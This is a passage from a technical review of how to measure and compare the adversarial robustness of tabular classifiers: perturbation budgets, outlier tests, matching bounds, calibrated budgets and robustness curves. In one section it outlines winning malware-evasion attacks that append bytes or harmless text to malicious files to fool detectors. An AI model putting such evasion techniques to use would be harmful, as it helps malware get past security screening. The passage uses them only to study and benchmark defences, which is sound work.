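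They detect outliers by calculating the Mahalanobis distance between the changed row's code and the average code of the training data. Erdemir and colleagues use the same kind of distance to measure how far a row moves, but here it measures how unusual the row is after the change. A tiny edit to an unusual application can therefore fail this test, while a large edit towards the average can pass.

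They then define

in-distribution success rate = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

The table compares their attack with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on a standard neural network.

| Data | FGSM success | FGSM outliers | FGSM in-distribution success | Code attack success | Code attack outliers | Code attack in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
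| Phishing | 94.6% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

FGSM had an L∞ budget of 0.5 on every dataset, yet its outlier rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The same budget can therefore produce ordinary rows in one dataset and outliers in another.

The exact rates are less reliable. He and colleagues judge outliers by the same kind of code that their attack manipulates, which favours their attack over FGSM. Their printed test also compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. If their software does the same, codes can lie four to five times too far from the average before they count as outliers. Multiplying the two rates is also an approximation. If half of all attacks succeed and half of all changed rows are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but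 the true share of successful attacks that are not outliers could be from 0% to 50%.

The attack also has no direct limit on changes to the original columns. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 rows, the network rebuilt 74% of categorical values correctly, so it would alter about three of the 11 categorical columns even without an attack. On the census data, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 columns, and attempts to reduce that number had little effect.

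An ordinary-looking row can still break a domain rule or be expensive to produce. Testing whether rows look ordinary is most useful when the defender screens for anomalies. Evaluators could then run the defender's own detector instead of a separate autoencoder.

### Natural error as a yardstick

Some users need to know whether a prediction would survive ordinary mistakes in the data. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define the robustness of a single prediction as

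1 − P(f(x + e) ≠ f(x)),

where e is a random error drawn from a distribution chosen for the application. The definition does not ask whether the original prediction was correct. An insurer, for example, could use it to check whether a rejected customer would still have been rejected if the recorded details were slightly different.

Suppose each of the three scored columns for the loan applicant with a score of −0.24 has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The prediction then has a robustness of 81%. If the bank knows the loan amount and the number of accounts exactly, only income can be wrong, and robustness rises to 99%.

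The distance from a row to its nearest adversarial example does not determine the probability that random error changes its prediction. A row that is very close to the decision boundary in one direction but far from it in all others can have the same probability as a row that is further away but has the boundary on several sides. On two small datasets, Scher and Trügler found that ranking rows by this probability gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the nearest adversarial example.

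They also tested a neural network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather data include ten alternative estimates for each hour, and the differences between them show how uncertain the inputs are and how their errors are correlated. Most predictions had a robustness close to 100%, and none fell below 50%. A laboratory could estimate input errors in a similar way by measuring the same blood sample or the same gene's activity several times.

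To estimate the probability, Scher and Trügler draw 10,000 random errors for each row and count how often the prediction changes. They warn that this method fails in high dimensions because the samples cannot cover the whole area around a row. Poor coverage is a serious problem for finding rare failures or the worst possible change, but it matters less for estimating the probability, since 10,000 independent samples give a standard error of at most half a percentage point regardless of the number of columns.

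Describing the errors is harder, because a covariance matrix for 756 columns has 286,146 separate entries. Even for ten weather variables, ten estimates are too few, because the resulting matrix always assigns zero error to at least one combination of them. A mistake in this description affects every sample, and drawing more samples does not correct it.

Turning natural error into an attack budget is also risky. Suppose the errors are independent and each column is measured in units of its own error's standard deviation. In a table with two columns, an L2 budget must be about 2.4 to cover 95% of natural errors. With 100 columns it must be about 11, and with 756 about 29. An attacker with a budget of 29 could move a linear score by 29 times the standard deviation that natural error gives it, which would practically never happen by accident. Measurement error can justify a limit for one column,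 but in a wide table a worst-case attack within those limits no longer resembles measurement error.

### What attackers change in practice

The most concrete evidence of how attackers work comes from a malware-evasion competition. The winning attacks, which Erdemir and colleagues reused, added material to malicious files without breaking them. One added bytes step by step until a known model's score fell far enough or the file exceeded 5 MB. The others added a new section containing either 10,000 copies of one byte value or 10,000 bytes of text from a harmless file, such as a Microsoft licence agreement.

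The step-by-step attack got 832 of every 1,000 files past the network it was designed to fool. Adding licence text worked for 123, and adding copies of a single byte value worked for 168 or 35, depending on the value. These attacks changed only three groups of features, which may explain why the mask, which reflects the columns an attacker can change, was the best defence on this data at the largest training change. It resisted 95.8% of attacks, compared with at most 89.7% for the other unequal limits, including those based on estimated feature importance.

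Distance is a poor guide to how hard it is to add bytes to a file. If an attacker adds 10,000 copies of one byte value to a 90,000-byte file, the added bytes make up 10% of the new file. In a 990,000-byte file, they make up only 1%. The attacker does the same work in both cases, but the first edit could exceed a budget based on byte shares while the second stays within it.

For fraud, the evidence is less direct. Darknet prices show what attackers can buy, but not which purchases help them get past a detector. Competition entrants may behave differently from criminals, who usually don't know the model's score. A bank with records of confirmed fraud could compare false applications with the corrected details and use the differences to decide which columns an attack should change.

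### The case for a plain norm

A plain norm is practical because anyone with the same data, scaling and budget can repeat the test, and nobody has to price changes to hundreds of columns. Ben-Tov and colleagues object to hand-set money costs because a price list for home loans is useless for detecting phishing. When Simonetto and colleagues chose an L2 budget for their 2024 benchmarks, the alternatives had not been tested against human judgement or against each other. Replacing L2 with any of them would have complicated the benchmarks without good evidence that it made them more realistic.

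However, the advantage is smaller than it seems. Kireev and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide how large a distance is acceptable, which takes knowledge of the application. Rescaling also determines how much a change in one column counts relative to a change in another, and a single extreme row can alter this weighting.

A perturbation budget based on a plain norm is reasonable for comparing models on a fixed table with published scaling. Even a rough list of which columns an attacker can change, and at what cost, is likely to be more informative for deciding whether to use a model. If the costs are uncertain, the evaluator can repeat the test with costs several times higher and lower to see whether the preferred model changes.

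## Choosing budgets from the data and comparing datasets

Comparing scores across datasets is harder than comparing models on one dataset, even when the model, attack and budget stay the same. The table below shows results at two L2 budgets for STG, the most robust network in the 2024 sweep by Simonetto and colleagues. The accuracies cover only the attacked class, which is phishing addresses in one dataset and patients who died in the other.

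| STG | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 63 | 186 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.3% | 77.6% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Correct predictions that survive, budget 0.25 | 87% | 91% |
| Correct predictions that survive, budget 0.5 | 62% | 82% |

STG's robust accuracy is higher on phishing than on intensive care at a budget of 0.25, but lower at 0.5. As a fraction of clean accuracy, its robust accuracy is higher on intensive care at both budgets.

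Adjusting the budget for the number of features changes the order of the datasets again. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly across the phishing features changes each one by 0.063. The same change per feature on the intensive-care data requires a budget of 0.86. Interpolating between the tested budgets gives STG a robust accuracy of about 54% at that budget, below the 58.0% on phishing.

A mail provider can use robust accuracy to see how many phishing addresses its filter still catches, while the surviving share measures the attack's damage. But none of these calculations shows whether a distance of 0.5 is as easy to achieve in a web address as in a hospital record, or how much of the loss a better model could have avoided.

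### A ceiling computed from the rows

Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, calculate how much loss is unavoidable on a given set of rows. Their method is a version of the matching limit described earlier that also covers classes of unequal size. Two rows conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can change both into the same third row, so that any model must get one of them wrong. If M is the largest number of conflicting pairs that use each row only once, no model's robust accuracy on n rows can exceed

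1 − M/n.

Take four loan applicants and a single column, rescaled income.

| Applicant | Income | Outcome | Reachable incomes, L∞ budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | repaid | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| B | 0.38 | defaulted | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| C | 0.46 | repaid | 0.41 to 0.51 |
| D | 0.70 | defaulted | 0.65 to 0.75 |

B conflicts with both A and C but can belong to only one pair, so M is 1 and the bound is 75%.

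A model must make at least M errors because pairs with no row in common cause separate errors. To prove that M errors are enough, Vos and Verwer use König's theorem, which covers networks whose links all run between two groups of points. In such a network, the largest number of links with no shared endpoint equals the smallest number of points that touch every link. If the points are rows and the links are conflicts, there are M rows whose removal leaves no conflicts among the rest. In the example, a model can ignore B and predict repayment for incomes up to 0.58 and default above that. It then classifies A, C and D correctly whatever the attacker does.

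### Setting budgets by the ceiling

At budgets below 0.04, none of the four applicants conflict and the bound is 100%. It drops to 75% at 0.04 and to 50% at 0.12, where C and D begin to conflict. A model can reach 50% by giving every applicant the same prediction, so larger budgets cannot lower the bound further. On any table, the bound never falls below the share of the most common class.

Vos and Verwer argue that arbitrary budgets can make a comparison of methods worthless. An L∞ budget of 0.1 had no effect on the bound for their cylinder-bands dataset, but on blood-transfusion it meant that no model could beat a constant prediction. They therefore test each dataset at three budgets, chosen so that the bound lies at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range. For example, if 60% of a bank's loans are repaid, the range runs from 100% down to 60%, and the three budgets are those at which the bound is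 90%, 80% and 70%.

The bound also helps explain low scores. On some datasets, optimal decision trees only one or two levels deep matched the bound on their training rows, so no model could have scored higher on those rows.

The rule works less well when one class is rare. In the botnet data, 0.7% of the rows are botnet traffic, so the bound can fall only from 100% to 99.3%, and it would be about 99.8%, 99.7% and 99.5% at the three budgets. Using equal numbers of rows from each class would give a more useful range.

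The bound also depends on who can attack. If only phishing addresses can change, a phishing row conflicts with a legitimate one only when the attacker can turn it into that exact row. Conflicts then begin when the budget equals the full distance between the two rows, instead of half of it. The proof still holds because it uses only the set of rows that each original can become.

### Many features and few rows

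Under an L∞ budget of ε, two rows conflict only if they differ by at most 2ε in every column. Each added column adds a condition, so conflicts become rare in wide tables, even when the classes overlap completely.

Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and the columns are independent, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. No model's expected accuracy on new rows can exceed 50%. At a budget of 0.1, two random rows have a 36% chance of being close enough in a given column for their perturbed values to meet. The chance that they are close enough in every column is 0.6% with five columns and about 4 in 10 trillion with 28.

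With 1,000 rows in each class, the five-column table has about 6,000 conflicts, or six per row, and its bound is close to 50%. The 28-column table almost certainly has none, so its bound is 100%. That table would need about 1.6 million rows in each class before we would expect a single conflict.

The 100% is correct for those rows, because a model that had memorised them could get them all right, but it gives no information about new rows. Real columns are usually correlated, which makes conflicts more common than in this example, but the bound on a wide table can still be far too high. One check is to recompute it on random halves of the data. If it is clearly higher on the halves, it would probably fall further with more rows.

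Yes/no columns have a similar effect. On a 0–1 scale, two rows that differ in two yes/no columns are at least √2 apart. An L2 budget of 0.5 per row can close a gap of at most 1, so these rows never conflict, even if all their other values match.

The same pattern appears in a real table of smartphone sensor data, with 561 features, 2,947 rows and six types of activity. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distances between its rows of different classes. The closest two were 0.26 apart in L∞ and 1.26 in L2. If every row can change, conflicts begin at half these distances, 0.13 and 0.63, so the ceiling on robust accuracy is still 100% at an L2 budget of 0.5. Risse and colleagues say that any classifier must trade accuracy for robustness starting at the full distance, which is correct only if one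 of the two rows stays fixed.

### A budget that defeats one correct prediction in ten

Gerlach and colleagues set the budget by its effect on a reference model. They train an ordinary random forest on 80% of the rows and use an exact solver to find which predictions on the remaining rows an attacker could flip at a trial budget. They then adjust the budget until the attack flips about 10% of the forest's correct predictions. They aim for a low rate because detectors are likely to flag large changes.

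The table lists the resulting L∞ budgets and how forests from a later experiment scored at those budgets. Gerlach and colleagues tuned these forests for both clean and robust accuracy.

| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.06 | 73% | 70% | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97% | 86% | 11% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
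| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 58% | 41% | 29% |
| Adult (census) | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% | 1% |
| Transaction fraud | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% | 87% |

The largest budget is about 400 times the smallest. On the bank's rescaled columns, the largest would allow income to change by $7,200 and the smallest by $18. Gerlach and colleagues do not state how they scaled their own columns, so readers cannot convert the budgets into real amounts for that data.

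If the calibration carried over to other forests, each would lose about 10% of its correct predictions or less, since tuning favoured robustness. On the fraud data, however, the later forest lost 87%, even though calibration itself looked very stable there, with the budget varying by only about 2% over ten repetitions. A likely explanation is that robust accuracy falls very steeply near this budget, so a small difference between two forests determines the outcome for most rows. The later forest may also have had deeper trees. On the fraud, Adult and German Credit data, deeper trees led to smaller calibrated budgets, while the number of trees made little difference.

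Other models withstood the same budget on the fraud data. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced GROOT, which chooses each split in a tree assuming that an attacker will move nearby rows across it. A forest of GROOT trees fell from 77% to 76%, and a robustly trained boosted model stayed at 78%. Because the solver is exact, the ceiling on those test rows must be at least about 78%, so the ordinary forest's 10% reflects that forest's weakness. Gerlach and colleagues caution that models can also gain robustness by mostly predicting the most common class, so readers need the class shares to judge how useful a robust model is.

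Calibration keeps the difficulty roughly constant, as does the shrinking budget of Vilucchio and colleagues. If irrelevant columns make the reference forest easier to attack, the budget shrinks to compensate, and the forest's score no longer reflects the columns' effect. Calibration can show whether a defence beats an ordinary forest on each table, but it is a poor way to find out whether models are less robust on wide, noisy tables.

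### Whole curves and the area under them

Plotting robust accuracy at many budgets avoids having to choose one. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one budget. The choice of budget can change how models rank. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an adversarially trained network was the most robust of four defended networks at an L∞ budget of 1/255, with 62% robust accuracy, and the least robust at 8/255, with 8%.

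Testing a few more budgets does not rule out such reversals. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust than the other at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second.

Plotting robustness against budget can show that the ranking of two datasets depends on the budget, but it doesn't determine which dataset is more robust overall. STG's curves for the phishing and intensive-care datasets cross at a budget of about 0.4. Rescaling the intensive-care budgets to allow the same change per feature as for phishing moves the crossing to about 0.6.

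The area under the curve reduces it to one number. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide this area by the clean accuracy and the width of the budget range:

R = (area under f between ε₀ and ε₁) / (f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)).

Here f(ε) is accuracy at budget ε, and ε₀ is usually zero. If the attack never lowers accuracy, R is 1. The next table applies the formula to STG, using straight lines to connect the accuracies at the tested budgets.

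| Budget range | Average accuracy, phishing | Average accuracy, intensive care | R, phishing | R, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 78.5% | 70.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0 to 1 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Without the division by clean accuracy, the order of the datasets depends on where the range ends. With it, intensive care ranks first in both rows, but any model that gives every input the same label gets an R of 1, however inaccurate it is.

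Kunhardt and colleagues warn that R misleads when chance levels differ, as they do between a task with two classes and one with ten. They suggest that d′, a measure from signal detection theory, would probably be needed in such cases. For a detector,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that flags rows at random has a d′ of zero, whatever share it flags.

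This measure, d′, would suit benchmarks that score only the attacked class. On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from under 5% to about 59%. Under attack, d′ is about 1.2 with adversarial training and at least 0.4 without it. Adversarial training may still help, but by much less than one would infer from the two accuracies alone.

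### Budgets in units of spread, noise or class distance

A budget can also use a unit taken from the data. He et al. proposed a measure called sensitivity, which divides the change in each numerical column by that column's standard deviation and adds up the results. The same change therefore counts for more in a column that varies less. However, the sum grows with the number of numerical columns. A change of 0.1 standard deviations in every numerical column gives 0.4 on their version of the Adult data, which has four such columns, and 3.0 on breast-cancer data with 30. Dividing by the number of numerical columns would remove this effect.

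A column's standard deviation includes real differences between rows as well as noise. To see what changes if we measure the budget in units of the noise alone, we can compare two tables with Gaussian feature noise like those in the earlier theory. Half the distance between the class means is one noise standard deviation in the first table and two in the second.

| L2 budget | Best robust accuracy, closer classes | Best robust accuracy, more distant classes |
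|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 noise standard deviations | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Half of the way to the midpoint between the classes | 69.1% | 84.1% |

Datasets with well-separated classes have an advantage under a noise-based budget. A distance-based budget removes part of that advantage because it allows the attacker larger perturbations on those datasets. A noise-based budget suits questions about measurement error, but it requires an estimate of the noise, which a single recorded table does not provide.

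Class distances are easier to compute, and they show why the same budget can be harmless on one dataset and severe on another. Risse and colleagues found that the closest images from different classes were 0.88 apart in L∞ for handwritten digits but only 0.07 apart for traffic signs. A budget of 0.03 covers about 3% of that distance for the digits and almost half of it for the signs. L1 and L2 distances depended mainly on the number of inputs.

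The smallest class distance is an unstable unit, though, because a single pair of rows determines it. Risse and colleagues removed duplicates before measuring. In a loan table, two applicants with identical entries may have different outcomes, which makes the smallest distance zero. A low percentile of the distances would be more stable, but it would still shrink as the table gains rows.

### Counts of changed features, and what published studies report

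He and colleagues warned in 2024 that counts of changed features, although they need no scaling, are comparable only within one dataset, because each dataset has its own number of features. Against logistic regression, the one-step gradient attack FGSM changed an average of 3.7 features on Adult and 4.3 on German Credit. Adult has 12 features and German Credit has 20, so the attack changed a larger share of the features on Adult (31%) than on German Credit (22%). The total number of features is not clearly the right divisor, however, because FGSM tends to leave categorical features unchanged, and Adult has only four numerical features and German Credit only five.

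Published studies seldom use the same datasets, which makes these problems harder to manage. The 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed used 61 datasets, more than half of which appeared in only one study. Twelve studies used a single dataset and 22 used two. One dataset, on iris flowers, dates from 1936, and no one has an obvious reason to attack a model trained on it.

Using the same dataset does not guarantee comparable results either, because researchers prepare the data differently. The loan data used by Simonetto and colleagues have 28 features before encoding and 47 afterwards. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly comes to 0.094 per feature with 28 features and 0.073 with 47.

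The attacks also differ in the constraints they enforce. Only 13 of the 53 studies enforced all three kinds that Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for, namely fixed features, valid values and relations between features. Nineteen tested their attacks against at least one defence. Some reported success rates or robust accuracy, and six reported the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the field lacks standard benchmarks and agreed evaluation criteria. They call *TabularBench* a step in the right direction, but limited in scope.

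These figures cover only papers that introduce or apply attacks, because the review left out work that mainly tests defences or measures robustness with existing attacks. Its search ended in March 2025, before *TabAttackBench* and *FraudBench* appeared.

### Matching the method to the question

Training methods can be compared across many datasets without a common scale by averaging their ranks. Vos and Verwer (2022) did this for eight methods over all datasets and budgets. Average ranks show the order of the methods, but they don't show how small the differences are. The best method had an average rank of 1.6 and the worst 5.2, although their mean robust accuracies, 73.5% and 69.2%, were only about four points apart.

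A bank cannot tell from ranks whether its fraud detector is safer than its credit model. It needs results for attacks of similar cost or likelihood on both tables, and each model's false-alarm rate. If the tables have enough rows, the bank can then use the matching bound to check whether a low score is due to the data. None of this information is available for the STG comparison, so the scores are not enough to determine which model is more robust.

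| Method | What it holds equal | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Same L2 budget | Total distance | Change per feature, effect of yes/no columns, class overlap |
| L2 budget scaled by √d | Change per feature, if spread evenly | Effect of changes to a few columns |
| Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy | Starting level | False alarms, meaning of the budget |
| Matching bound at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range (Vos and Verwer) | Position of the ceiling on the tested rows | Real size of the change, number of rows relative to features |
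| 10% success rate (Gerlach and colleagues) | Damage to a reference forest | Strength of the attacker, quality of the forest |
| Robustness curve (Risse and colleagues) | Range of budgets shown | Meaning of each budget |
| Normalised area, R (Kunhardt and colleagues) | Starting level and range of budgets | Chance level, meaning of each budget |
| Change in standard deviations (He and colleagues) | Spread of each numerical column | Number of columns, share of the spread that is noise |
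| Budget in noise units | Size relative to random error | Distance between classes |
| Budget in class distances | Size relative to the gap between classes | Noise, number of rows |
| Same number of changed features | Number of edits | Width of the table, difficulty of each edit |
| Same cost | Attacker's spending | Attacker's gain, accuracy of the prices |
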